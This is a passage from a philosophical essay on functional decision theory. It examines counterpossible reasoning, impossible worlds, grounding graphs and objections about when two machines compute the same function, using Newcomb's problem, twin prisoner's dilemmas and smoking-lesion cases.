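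Yudkowsky and Soares give another example that is closer to what they need. If Fermat's last theorem were false, we should expect elliptic curves, a family of curves that number theorists study, to have different properties. The theorem has been proved, so this is a real counterpossible, and it has content because the proof relied on a link between the theorem and such curves. But that link is a chain of deductions, like the one that led from the decision of Drescher's agent to a digit of π, and everyone agrees that the digit should stay fixed.

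The mathematicians' example can fit better if the agent is put back into a state of ignorance. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) argues that supposing f(x) = b when f(x) is really a makes sense only as a change to our picture of the world, not as a claim about the world. He considers deriving consequences from the false equation while blocking the harmful ones, but prefers to erase information until more than one decision is consistent with what remains. The agent then compares scenarios that are each free of contradiction.

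Erasure gives a sensible answer in Drescher's problem, where an agent who sees that the large box is full can infer that either she takes only that box or the digit of π is zero, but not both. If she erases what she saw, her decision and the digit are independent again. She then has a 0.9 chance of the million if she supposes that she takes only the large box, and a 0.1 chance if she supposes that she takes both. With the usual $1,000 in the small box, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for taking only the large box and $101,000 for taking both.

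But she could also restore consistency by keeping what she saw and erasing the predictor's rule for filling the box. The box is then full whatever she decides, so she should take both boxes. Either erasure makes both decisions consistent, but which decision is better depends on what she erases. Leong presents his scheme as informal and leaves general techniques for choosing what to erase to later work.

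### Impossible worlds

Philosophers who reject Williamson's view usually add impossible worlds to the standard theory. A counterpossible is then true if its second part holds in the most similar impossible worlds where its first part holds. In 1997 Daniel Nolan proposed that every possible world is more similar to the actual world than any impossible world is, which keeps impossible worlds from affecting ordinary conditionals.

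Huang and Wen think that this treats very different impossibilities alike. They give the example "if gold had atomic number 50, gold would still be a metal". Gold has atomic number 79, and on a common view it could not have had any other. Yet we still use ordinary logic when we suppose that it did. Their system therefore has three layers, with metaphysically possible worlds at the centre, then impossible worlds that obey classical logic, and finally worlds where classical logic can fail. In this last layer, "A and B" may be true while A is false, because the model assigns a truth value to each sentence separately. They prove that their rules of inference are sound and complete for this system, meaning that the rules yield all and only the valid inferences.

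This shows that one can deny that all counterpossibles are trivially true and still have a well-behaved logic, which answers the objection that everything follows from a falsehood. It helps less in finding out what would be in the box. A world with a different output must drop at least one of ordinary logic, the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of the agent's function, because together they rule that output out. A world that drops arithmetic or the definition can stay in the middle layer, but one that drops logic belongs in the outer layer, where the truth values are arbitrary.

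The model's selection function picks the worlds that count for each supposition. For an impossible supposition, the basic system requires little more than that the supposition be true in those worlds, so one model can pick worlds where the box is empty and another can pick worlds where it is full. The system also has no probabilities, so an FDT agent would have to add them.

Nolan's condition creates a further problem for FDT. Suppose an agent knows exactly which function she runs, and asks what would happen if her decision function output "two boxes". There are possible worlds where she runs a different function that outputs "two boxes", and under Nolan's condition these are closer than any impossible world where her actual function does. Keeping her function fixed while changing its output, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, therefore violates the condition.

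### Graphs of what grounds what

Jonathan Schaffer and Alastair Wilson have developed another approach, which extends causal graphs to grounding. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. For example, many philosophers think that the set containing only the number 2 exists because 2 exists, and not the other way round, even though both facts are necessary. A graph of grounding can therefore contain nodes whose values could not have been different, and one can intervene on them as on any other node. The treatment of the cicadas and the factors of 13 by Baron and his co-authors is closely related.

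This theory looks closer to what FDT needs than any other existing theory. If it is sound, it is legitimate to put a necessary fact in a graph and set it to a false value, and the one-way arrow from the logical node to the act is of a familiar kind.

However, FDT's arrow runs from a function's output to physical events in two different places, and this is not obviously a case of grounding. Someone who accepts grounding in general can still agree with the causal theorist that arithmetic only describes what a calculator's circuits do. The general theory of grounding also does not determine which mathematical facts ground which others. It is easy to accept that a set depends on its members, but much harder to say whether 6288 + 1048 = 7336 grounds 7336 − 1048 = 6288, or the reverse, or neither.

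### Changing what the words mean

Alexander Kocurek, a causal decision theorist who grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument, gives the most direct reply to Schwarz on probability. His *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) describes FDT as a form of imaging. An agent who images on a supposition moves the probability of each world where the supposition is false to the most similar world where it is true. CDT images on the proposition that the agent performs an act, and FDT images on the proposition that her decision algorithm ranks that act highest.

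Kocurek distinguishes how a theorist uses words such as "not" and "and" to state the axioms of probability from how an agent uses them in her own thinking. An agent might suppose "A and not A". If her "not" means the same as the theorist's, A and its negation both get probability 1, and the axioms fail. But if her "not" works in some non-classical way under the supposition, the theorist can give probability 1 to her sentence "A and not A" and still give probability 0 to A's being both true and untrue in the ordinary sense. Her probabilities can therefore stay coherent however strange her suppositions are.

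He then reads counterpossible suppositions in general as shifts in the interpretation of the terms that state them, an approach he developed with Ethan Jerzak. To decide whether a counterpossible holds, an agent considers pairs of an interpretation of her words and a possible world. She checks whether the "then" part is true at the pairs where the "if" part is true. This approach needs no impossible worlds. Kocurek and Jerzak proved that, for a simple language of conditionals, it gives the same logic as impossible worlds do.

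This is a good answer to Schwarz's objection about probability, and it makes counterpossible reasoning less mysterious, because people are good at imagining that words mean something else. The difficulty is that changing the meaning of a word doesn't move any money. Suppose that an agent's function in fact outputs "one box", and that she reinterprets "my function's output" so that "my function's output is two boxes" is true. The new interpretation can be paired with any of these worlds:

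| What she does | The opaque box | How the world compares |
|---|---|---|
| takes both boxes | empty | FDT's usual hypothetical |
| takes both boxes | full | a result that CDT allows |
| takes one box | full | the actual world, described in different words |

The interpretation alone makes the supposition true in all three rows, so a defender of FDT needs a reason to give the first row the most weight. Kocurek accepts that agents use only a small set of reasonable pairs, that context determines which pairs are reasonable, and that the problem of counterpossibles therefore remains in a sense. The theory of impossible worlds has the same problem, because somebody has to say which worlds are most similar.

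### Finding the arrows

An investigator can test whether one machine affects another by tampering with the first and watching the second. Judea Pearl and others have worked out in detail when experiments, and sometimes observations alone, are enough to recover a causal graph. The methods have limits, but two investigators who disagree about an arrow in the graph usually know what kind of evidence would settle it.

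Nobody has a comparable method for testing logical arrows. A technician can load a different program onto both machines, and both outputs will change, but this shows only that the outputs depend on which program the machines run. To test the arrow from the logical node, she would have to keep the program and the input the same, change the value of the function, and see what else changes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that discovering such dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and they are not sure that Pearl's framework can represent them satisfactorily. Levinstein and Soares reply in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that in every problem they discuss it is clear what an FDT agent should take to depend on her algorithm. That is fair for twins and for predictors who run a copy of the agent, because the story specifies the connection. But an agent who met a predictor outside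 a thought experiment would have to work out the connection herself.

A game that Chris_Leong describes suggests that there may not always be a fact to discover. Two people each choose A or B. A predictor knows that each will choose A if told that the other will choose A or that the other will choose the same as they do. The predictor tells the first person that the second will choose A, and tells the second that the first will choose the same as she does. The first person treats the other's choice as fixed, so her graph has no arrow from her own decision to it. The second person's graph has one, because she believes that the other's choice will match hers whatever she does. Both have been told the truth about the same pair of choices. Leong infers that logical counterfactuals are more about what an agent knows than about the world. A defender of logical dependence could say that one of the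 graphs is mistaken, but would need a way to find out which.

Kocurek suggests that there may be no single graph or similarity ordering that works everywhere, and that artificial agents could learn which ones earn the most utility in a range of typical situations. Engineers could train thousands of programs on Newcomb's problem, some with an arrow from the logical node to the prediction and some without. The programs with the arrow would earn more if the predictor was reasonably accurate. But the training would vary the programs, not the output of any one function, and the predictor would respond to whichever program it was given. A causal decision theorist could accept every result, agree that building the arrow into a machine is profitable, and still deny that the prediction depends on the output of a function.

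## When two machines count as computing the same function

A logical node should have arrows only to machines that compute its function. Subjunctive dependence, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, therefore requires that there be a fact about which function a machine computes. Under the common-cause account, an investigator only has to trace the machines' history, which is possible without knowing what they compute.

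### MacAskill's two calculators

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines two calculators, one ordinary and one from a foreign country, that are identical except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not.

| Keys pressed | Ordinary display | Foreign display |
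|---|---|---|
| 6288 + 1048 | 7336 | −7336 |
| 1048 − 6288 | −5240 | 5240 |

If the minus sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the answer, so the two machines run different algorithms. But if people there put the sign in front of positive numbers and leave negative numbers unmarked, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and that the algorithm each one runs depends on how people interpret its display.

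The same doubt applies to a predictor who simulates an agent. Whether the simulation runs the agent's algorithm depends on how we interpret its output. If it does, FDT recommends taking one box, and if it doesn't, FDT recommends taking both. MacAskill concludes that FDT gives no definite advice even in the case that suits it best. He expects the same problem for any account that requires only that the algorithms be similar.

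A sensible way to find out what the minus sign means is to look at how people use the displays. If a foreign merchant sees −7336 and loads 7336 sacks of grain, the sign presumably means "positive" there. But this makes the function depend on local custom. It would be strange if two distant displays stopped depending on the same mathematical fact because a government had changed its notation.

### The subroutine reply

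One defender of FDT agrees that a calculator's properties can't depend on how people interpret it, and concludes that the two calculators compute different functions. The ordinary one takes 2 + 2 to 4, and the foreign one takes it to −4. But he argues that the foreign calculator has to work out 4 before it can show −4. On his view, it uses the ordinary calculator's function as a subroutine, so both displays depend on the value of that function.

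A commenter replied that the ordinary calculator might instead be the one that works out −4 and then drops the minus sign. If f is the ordinary function and g the foreign one, then g = −f and f = −g, and nothing in their values makes either more basic.

Looking inside the machines may settle which function the foreign calculator computes. If it contains the same adding circuit as the ordinary calculator, followed by a component that switches the sign, it is reasonable to call the ordinary function the subroutine. But the foreign manufacturer could instead have built a machine that starts at zero and counts down by 6288 and then by 1048, with no component that switches the sign at the end. We can say that its counter holds −7336 or that it holds 7336 in foreign notation, so MacAskill's question about the display applies to the counter too.

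A machine can contain a subroutine without its display depending on the subroutine's result. It could add 6288 and 1048, multiply the sum by zero and show 0, as it would for any other sum. Another machine might show only whether the sum is even, so its display would be the same for 7336, the correct sum, as for 7338. To know how far a display depends on the sum, we need to know how it changes when the sum changes.

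### The mapping reply

A comment under MacAskill's critique takes a different approach and calls the two calculators "clearly isomorphic", meaning that one can turn either into the other by relabelling. Suppose one machine computes f and another computes g. They match in this sense if there is a reversible relabelling φ of the inputs and a reversible relabelling ψ of the outputs such that, for every input x,

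g(φ(x)) = ψ(f(x)).

For the calculators, φ leaves the keys unchanged and ψ switches the sign. If a predictor's simulation gives its answers in French, ψ turns "one box" into "une boîte".

On this view, reversing the roles of the calculators doesn't change what they display. If the logical node holds the value of f and we set it to 7337, the ordinary calculator shows 7337 and the foreign one shows −7337. If the node holds the value of g and we set it to −7337, the calculators show the same numbers. The mapping reply also removes the dependence on local custom, because whether a relabelling exists is a fact about the machines.

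Relabellings are too easy to find. If only one output has to match, we can relabel "7336" as "pink" and say that the sum on one calculator matches the colour of another. The smoking lesion is a more serious example. Suppose everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. "Has the lesion" then maps perfectly on"smokes". If that mapping were enough to make them the same function, the lesion would depend on the agent's choice, which functional decision theorists deny.

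Changing the inputs helps to distinguish a simulation of an agent from her lesion. Her decision procedure takes the advantages and disadvantages of smoking as input. If the government introduced a heavy fine, an agent who weighs the disadvantages would give up smoking, and so would her simulation if the fine were included in its input, but her lesion would remain. The simulation therefore matches her over a range of inputs, while the lesion matches her only as long as the inputs stay the same.

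### Two short programs

How wide that range should be depends on what we mean by "the same function". We could require two programs to have the same input-output table, to go through the same steps, or just to give the same outputs on the inputs that matter in the problem. Two short programs for playing a prisoner's dilemma show how these criteria differ. Each takes two numbers, the payoff c if both cooperate and the payoff d if both defect.

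Program P: if c > d, cooperate; otherwise defect.

Program Q: if c² > d², cooperate; otherwise defect.

| c | d | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | cooperate | cooperate |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | defect | defect |
| −1 | −3 | cooperate | defect |
| −3 | −1 | defect | cooperate |

The programs take different steps because only Q squares the payoffs. They give the same output in the usual twin prisoner's dilemma, which is the top row. They have the same table only if we exclude negative payoffs.

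Requiring two machines to take the same steps excludes too much. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their two calculators may differ in design, and a good predictor may take shortcuts that the agent doesn't. What counts as a step is also unclear, since the same source file can compile to different machine instructions on two kinds of chip.

Researchers who study programs that can read each other's source code faced a similar difficulty. According to LaVictoire, Barasz and colleagues (2014), earlier methods for getting such programs to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma required the programs to be identical or nearly so. Their programs instead reason about each other. For example, a program may cooperate if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them differently. But each program must be able to read the other's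 code, which the prisoners in the twin dilemma can't do.

Requiring the same table fits Yudkowsky and Soares's definition best, because mathematicians usually treat functions with the same table as the same function. But two programs then compute different functions if they differ on any input, even one that never arises. If the table includes negative payoffs, P and Q compute different functions even when they play for positive sums. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 also implies that no general procedure can determine whether two programs have the same table.

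A criterion that requires only the same outputs on the inputs that matter counts too many programs as computing the same function. Suppose program R cooperates whatever the payoffs are. It gives the same output as P in the twin dilemma, but it would still cooperate if P defected. An agent who treated R as her twin would cooperate and receive $1,000,000, when she could have defected and received $1,001,000. She also couldn't apply this criterion while deliberating, because she would have to know her own output to tell whether it matched R's.

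FDT seems to need something in between, such as agreement over a range of inputs similar to the actual one. P and Q agree whenever the payoffs aren't negative, whereas R agrees with P only when c is greater than d. This criterion gives the right answers for these three programs, but FDT has no rule for how wide the range should be.

### Rocks, walls and the economy

MacAskill's calculators illustrate a wider problem about physical computation. Most accounts of what it means for an object to run a program rely on a mapping from the object's physical states to the program's states. If any mapping is allowed, almost any object counts as running almost any program.

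Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary object, such as a rock, can count as running a program if we map its physical states to the program's states in the right way. Suppose a simple program alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. A rock changes slightly every second as its atoms move, so it passes through four different physical states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B and so runs the program. The same method works for a longer program, as long as the rock never returns to exactly the same state.

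John Searle wrote in 1990 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the right structure. He concluded that observers assign computation to an object and that it isn't part of the object's physics. MacAskill takes a similar view of the calculators.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did, not what it would have done if, for example, somebody had warmed it. He argued that to run a program, an object must also be able to go through the right states from a different starting state or with a different input. Chalmers admitted that this requirement alone is too weak, because an object with a reliable clock and an adjustable dial can meet it for simple programs. He therefore added that when a program's state has several parts, such as the digits in a memory,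 each part must correspond to a separate part of the object, and those parts must affect one another as the program specifies.

These requirements rule out rocks and walls as word processors, but they don't settle what the foreign calculator computes. For any other sum, it would also have shown the right number with the wrong sign, and its digits correspond to separate parts of the machine however we read the sign. Logic gates have the same ambiguity. A gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage means "true", and "or" if high voltage means "false".

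The wild mappings are a bigger problem for FDT than the sign is. MacAskill supposes that some process in the US economy happens to be isomorphic to FDT's algorithm. An FDT agent who imagines a different output would then have to imagine a different economy too, and this could change which box she should take. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, agrees in a comment on the critique that a successful account must avoid this consequence. He considers the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

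### Restricting the mappings

Chalmers's requirements are a good start for FDT, because they exclude a mapping that fits only what actually happened. It also helps to require that the mapping be much simpler than the computation. Otherwise one could match the ticks of a clock to the digits of π with a table that lists every digit, even though the digits would all come from the table. Switching a minus sign or translating from French would be allowed, because each takes very little computation.

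With these restrictions, two machines can count as linked in FDT if any acceptable mapping exists between them, so nobody has to decide which reading of a display is correct. The calculators are linked, and an economy would be linked to an agent's decision only if it had the detailed structure of her decision procedure. But there is no precise cutoff for what counts as a simple mapping.

A version of FDT proposed in 2026 replaces a definition of sameness with tests the agent can run. The agent starts with CDT's recommendation and looks for processes elsewhere that seem to match her own decision procedure. She tests each apparent match by looking for inputs on which the two give different results. She departs from CDT only if she expects to gain by it, after allowing for the chance that the match is false. The proposal avoids the economy problem in practice, since nobody has found a match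 between an agent and the economy that the agent could use. However, whether she should take one box then depends partly on how good she is at finding matches. Her tests also vary the input rather than the function's output for a fixed input.

Demski also replies, more generally, that questions such as whether an organism is suffering depend on which computations it performs, so we need facts about computation whether or not FDT is true. This is persuasive for people who accept a computational theory of mind, but MacAskill can reject such theories. Demski adds that an agent's probabilities are already partly subjective, and that her view of what depends on her function might be subjective too. He concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

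### Correlation that survives a choice of source code

Another proposal defines subjunctive dependence without mentioning functions. A predictor depends on an agent to the extent that its predictions use correlations that no choice of the agent's source code could break. If most brown-eyed people take one box, the predictor who looks only at eye colour will fill the box for a brown-eyed agent even if a designer has given that agent a two-boxing program. The designer's choice breaks the correlation, so the prediction doesn't subjunctively depend on the agent. If the predictor instead runs a copy of whatever program the designer installs, the prediction changes with the program and the correlation survives.

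This avoids the minus sign problem, because we only have to see whether the contents of the box change when the designer changes the program. The proposal was also meant to cover a predictor who has never seen the agent's program and infers her choice from her past behaviour.

In a published reply, a critic argues that the original definition already covers that case. Suppose the predictor has watched the agent play Newcomb's problem 100 times and fills the box if she took only one box in more than 50 of the games. The decision procedure she uses now also produced her earlier choices, which affected the prediction. If she supposes that the procedure outputs "one box", she should suppose that it did so in the earlier games too. He also objects that subjunctive dependence isn't always about predictions, and says he has not found an important decision problem that only the new definition covers.

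The reply about past behaviour assumes that all 101 choices are outputs of one function on one input. If the agent remembers the earlier games, her input differs each time, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's formula each input has its own node. An agent who can tell the games apart might also exploit the predictor by taking one box in slightly more than half of a long series of games and both boxes in the rest. The predictor would keep filling the box, and she would average nearly $1,000,500 a game. It is therefore no clearer whether she and her past selves count as making the same decision than whether the two calculators run the same algorithm.

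The new definition is also about programs instead of outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor who rewards only agents whose rule is to pick the alphabetically first option. A designer who expected her agent to meet this predictor should install that rule, although it is a bad way to make decisions. An FDT agent can't install a rule, because its program is fixed and it chooses only the program's output. The designer, like the technician who loads a new program onto both machines, learns only what depends on the program.

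### Noise and near-copies

FDT handles noisy predictions well. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if a predictor's model is imperfect, the dependence between the agent and the prediction "is weakened, but not eliminated". The graph keeps the arrow from the logical node to the prediction and adds an error term to the prediction. FDT still recommends taking one box as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005.

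Near-copies are harder, because they may compute different functions. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* considers two agents who both try to follow FDT. Neither has enough computing power to follow it exactly, so they use different approximations, such as random sampling or rules of thumb. The post gives each approximation its own logical node, with an arrow from the ideal theory. An agent who sets the output of her own approximation leaves the other agent's unchanged, so she defects.

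For example, suppose the ideal theory is, as far as the agents know, equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting. Suppose also that each approximation gives the ideal recommendation with probability 0.9, independently of the other. The two outputs then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

| How the agent evaluates her options | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| conditional probabilities | $820,000 | $181,000 |
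| setting her own approximation's output | $500,000 | $501,000 |

These are the same figures as for the two noisy devices, with the ideal theory in place of the firmware. FDT now treats the other agent's choice as CDT does, as the effect of a common source that the deciding agent's choice doesn't change. The post recommends using conditional probabilities instead, which removes the main difference between FDT and EDT.

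An agent might still cooperate because she thinks the two approximations could be exactly the same. If she gives this probability q, and otherwise treats the other agent's choice as fixed, cooperating is better by

q × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

With the usual payoffs, q only has to be slightly above 0.001. If defecting gained her $400,000 instead of $1,000, q would have to be above 0.4. The post argues that q will be too small in practice, because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory, and even the slightest difference makes two approximations distinct.

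That argument relies on a strict criterion of sameness. The post treats each logical node as a table of what the agent would do in every situation, so a difference in one situation makes the nodes distinct. If each situation has its own node, two agents can share the node for a simple prisoner's dilemma and differ elsewhere. But they would still need a reason to put two different approximations under one node before they know what either will output.

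When agents approximate an ideal, Newcomb's problem may have a different answer from the twin dilemma. If the predictor approximates the agent's own approximation, an arrow runs from her node to the prediction, and she should take one box. Two agents who approximate the same ideal separately have no such arrow between them. Lewis treated the other prisoner as the most readily available replica, but for FDT it matters whether the replica is a model of the agent or just resembles her.

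Another example is a machine that copies a person but leaves out a random 0.001% of the neurons, or about 860,000 of the 86 billion in a human brain. The copy would surely differ from the original in some situation, so the two don't have the same table. But if the missing neurons don't affect how the copy plays this game, the difference between the tables seems a poor reason to treat the two as unrelated.

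Agreement alone is a poor measure of whether near-copies compute the same function, because a program that always cooperates agrees 95% of the time with an agent who cooperates in 95% of games. A better measure would be how reliably the copy's choice changes when a change in the payoffs changes the original's choice. This measure comes in degrees, as a sensible account of near-copies should. But FDT's formula sets one function's output and follows the arrows from it in the graph, so someone has to decide whether a copy that responds the same way 95% of the time is a noisy version of the same function or an exact version of a different one.

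### What counts as a copy

The common-cause account is also somewhat vague about what counts as a copy. If an engineer in Tokyo translates the Paris program into another programming language, most people would call the result a copy. It is less clear whether the result is a copy if she reads the Paris program once and writes her own version from memory, or if she keeps half the original lines and replaces the rest.

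But an investigator can apply the common-cause account without deciding whether the programs count as copies. The account depends on which changes to the Paris program would have changed both outputs, and the investigator can check this for each line separately. Some lines may be a common cause of both outputs while others affect only one. The shared information that Janzing and Schölkopf measure is also a matter of degree.

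The account does not depend on notation either. If somebody swaps the labels 0 and 1 on the second noisy device, the probability that both devices output 1 falls from 0.41 to 0.09. The difference from independence changes from 0.16 to −0.16, so the correlation changes direction but not size, and the firmware still screens off the outputs from each other. For the foreign calculator, one would add a minus sign to its output equation and leave the rest of the graph unchanged.

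The vagueness also has less effect on a causal decision theorist's choices than on an FDT agent's. A causal decision theorist defects against an exact copy, a translation and a stranger alike, because her act doesn't affect what any of them does. An EDT agent needs only the probability that the other player will act as she does. An FDT agent may have to cooperate with one program and defect against another that differs from it by a few lines, and she needs a reason to treat them differently.

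## Treating the program itself as an ordinary common cause

An agent can agree with the causal theorist that the program is an ordinary common cause of her act and her copy's, yet not treat the copy's choice as fixed. On this middle position, she evaluates each option by supposing that she ran a program that chooses it. Her copy's program would then differ too, because if the engineer had written a different master copy, both machines would have run it. This supposition doesn't require any mathematical fact to be different, so the position seems to give FDT's answer in the twin prisoner's dilemma without a logical node.

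### Three suppositions

Suppose an agent runs a function f that outputs "cooperate" in her situation, and she asks what would happen if she defected. She could be supposing any of the following.

| Supposition | Could it be true? | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| f outputs "defect" | no | nothing, since f has the same outputs in every possible world |
| the program I run outputs "defect" | yes | a different program on her machine |
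| I defect | yes | a different program, or a fault that changes what she does |

The same distinctions apply to a calculator that is adding 6288 and 1048. "6288 + 1048 is 7337" can't be true. "The sum this calculator is doing comes to 7337" would be true if somebody had entered 6288 + 1049. "This calculator shows 7337" would also be true if a fault had changed the last digit. An FDT agent supposes that its function has a different output, which corresponds to the first statement. In the middle position, the agent supposes that it runs a different program, which corresponds to entering a different sum. A CDT agent intervenes on its act and leaves the program alone, which corresponds to the fault.

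Suppose an agent runs a function f on her decision problem x. The questions "What if I choose c?" and "What if f(x) = c?" are equivalent only if she has to keep running f. If she could have run another function, she could have chosen c without any change in what f outputs. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, treats the two questions as mathematically equivalent. He adds that f(x) = c may seem conceptually possible to the agent before she chooses, even when it is logically impossible.

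### Schwarz's alternative

In his criticism of FDT, Schwarz asked why the theory needs the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. He suggested that she could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This proposition is contingent and centred, meaning that it is about who one is, so it can be true of one person and false of another in the same world. Some possible agents choose A, and Schwarz didn't see why it would matter if they don't follow FDT. He complained that Yudkowsky and Soares don't say why they assume that an FDT agent is certain she follows FDT, or why they keep this certainty fixed in every supposition.

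In Newcomb's problem, the agent would compare being a one-boxer with being a two-boxer. The predictor is 99% accurate about both kinds of agent, so the options are worth $990,000 and $11,000, as they are under FDT. Schwarz offers this only as a simpler way to formulate FDT. He still thinks a rational agent takes both boxes.

His suggestion leaves open how the past would have differed if she had been another kind of agent. If she became a one-boxer after the prediction, the contents of the box would be the same. To get $990,000, she has to suppose that she was already a one-boxer when the predictor examined her.

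### Whatever algorithm the agent has

Kocurek makes a similar proposal by distinguishing two readings of "my decision algorithm". The sentence "the number of planets could have been nine" is ambiguous in the same way. It is false if it means that eight, the actual number, could have been nine, and plausible if it means that there could have been another planet. Philosophers call the first reading de re, about the thing itself, and the second de dicto, about whatever fits the description.

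On the de re reading, "my decision algorithm" refers in every possible world to the algorithm that the agent actually uses, which Kocurek writes as δ. The supposition that it has a different output is then impossible. On the de dicto reading, written δ̂, the phrase refers in each world to whatever algorithm she uses there. Since she could have used another algorithm, the supposition is contingent. Kocurek thinks this reading is arguably enough for the verdicts that FDT's advocates want. The agent still takes one box and smokes, and when Death has already predicted which city she will be in, she stays at home instead of spending an exhausting night fleeing.

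The two readings come to the same thing under a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness. With a double bar for "on the supposition that", and "outputs a" as shorthand for "ranks act a highest", it is:

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ outputs a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ outputs a) = 1

The agent is certain that she would still use her actual algorithm, δ, whether she supposes that the algorithm she uses outputs a or that δ outputs a. Each supposition therefore makes the other certain. Given a few modest assumptions about how suppositions behave, it follows that both lead to the same probabilities for everything else.

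Kocurek thinks people rarely meet this condition, because they can't look inside their own decision-making and don't know which algorithm they use. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who learns her algorithm through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. The condition may be more reasonable for artificial agents with access to their own source code, the kind of agent FDT's developers had in mind from the start. Such agents would need an account of counterpossibles.

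Knowing its own source code isn't enough for an agent to meet Counterfactual Robustness, though. The condition requires certainty about what the agent would run if its output were different, as the convinced theorist has, and not just certainty about what it does run. An artificial agent that has read its code can still suppose that the engineer had installed something else, just as a commuter who knows she took the bus can suppose that she had taken the train. An agent that hasn't yet worked out its output can also ask what is true if its program in fact outputs "defect", and it should keep the source code fixed when it answers. But that question is about conditional probability, which EDT uses as a guide to choice and which CDT and FDT reject as one.

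### The case against FDT′

Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a contingent version of their theory, which they call FDT′. An FDT′ agent goes through a list of decision functions, works out how much utility she would get by implementing each one instead of her own, and imitates the best. Her own function, d, does this search and isn't on the list.

They object that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has predicted the output of d. If the agent imagines only that she now implements some one-boxing function, the prediction is still about d, and the opaque box is no more likely to be full. To make the prediction match, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like the one-boxing function. She then needs to know what would follow if d had an output it doesn't have, which is the problem FDT′ was meant to avoid.

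This works only against an agent who imagines changing her program after the prediction. If she instead imagines having had the other program before the predictor examined her, then the predictor would have examined a one-boxing program and correctly predicted one-boxing, and she need not suppose anything false about d. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar supposition in another argument, where they imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box, which takes effect before the prediction, and one not to smoke, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first because it makes the million much more likely, and refuse the second because it doesn't improve her chance of survival. An ordinary causal theory can therefore distinguish a predictor from a lesion, as long as the agent evaluates a change that comes early enough.

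An early change to the program raises other problems. If the program has been managing the agent's savings for ten years, a completely different one would have left her with a different bank balance, which is irrelevant to how many boxes she should take. There are also many one-boxing programs to choose from, including one that always picks the alphabetically first option. The natural choice is d with a single exception added so that it gives the supposed output in this problem, which is a program an engineer could actually write.

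However, the objection succeeds in cases with some predictors. Suppose a logician worked out what d does in Newcomb's problem before anybody installed d in the agent, and the predictor relies on the logician's result without examining the agent. If the agent had run a different program, the logician's result and the prediction would have been the same. Under a contingent supposition, the agent should then take both boxes, while FDT recommends taking one. The argument against FDT′ therefore does not defeat Schwarz's and Kocurek's proposals in general, but it shows that they can't reproduce FDT's advice when the prediction and the agent's program have separate origins.

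### Decisions as common causes

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists should take one box, using a graph without a logical node. He separates the act from the decision situation, the complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. Ellery Eells had earlier explained the predictor's success by an unknown common cause of the decision situation and the prediction. In Eells's graph, an agent who knows her own decision situation learns nothing about the prediction from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn makes the decision situation itself the common cause, with one causal arrow to the act and another to the prediction. In his graph, an agent whose decision strongly influences the prediction should decide to take one box.

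Spohn's account requires the decision to come before the prediction, but the agent seems to make up her mind in front of the boxes. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one box all along and only discovers this when she deliberates, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The timing is less of a problem for a computer, because the program exists before the prediction even if nobody has run it on this problem.

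The graph doesn't extend directly to the twin prisoner's dilemma, where each prisoner has her own decision situation and neither situation causes the other prisoner's act. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give each variable in a graph a second variable for the mechanism that determines how it behaves. For an act, this mechanism is the agent's policy, the rule that produces the act. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the agent's policy. An agent who intervenes on her policy instead of her act therefore takes one box, even though every arrow in the graph represents physical causation.

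MacDermott and colleagues' physical graph for the twins has a node S for the shared source code, with arrows to both policies. Intervening on one agent's policy means changing what her code compiles into on her own machine. That leaves her twin's policy unchanged, so she defects. To get cooperation, they treat the policy as a logical variable. An intervention then changes how the code compiles everywhere, and the graph has an arrow from her policy to her twin's.

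They don't consider an agent who intervenes on S. If she sets S to different source code, both policies change, and she can cooperate without leaving the physical graph. The third row of this table adds that option to the ones they discuss.

| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| her act | take both boxes | defect |
| her policy, in a physical graph | take one box | defect |
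| the source code, in a physical graph | take one box | cooperate |
| her policy, in a logical graph | take one box | cooperate |

Setting the source code also avoids having to find the logical arrows, as FDT requires. MacDermott and colleagues think nobody can yet do this, even in principle. An engineer could load randomly chosen programs onto pairs of machines and record the payoffs.

### How far back the change should go

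If an agent may set the source code, it isn't obvious why she shouldn't set something earlier in the causal chain. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses a smoking lesion that affects which decision rule a person uses. It maintains that CDT is right to recommend smoking in this case. It argues that FDT should recommend smoking too, because the decisions of other people who share the agent's decision function don't matter to her.

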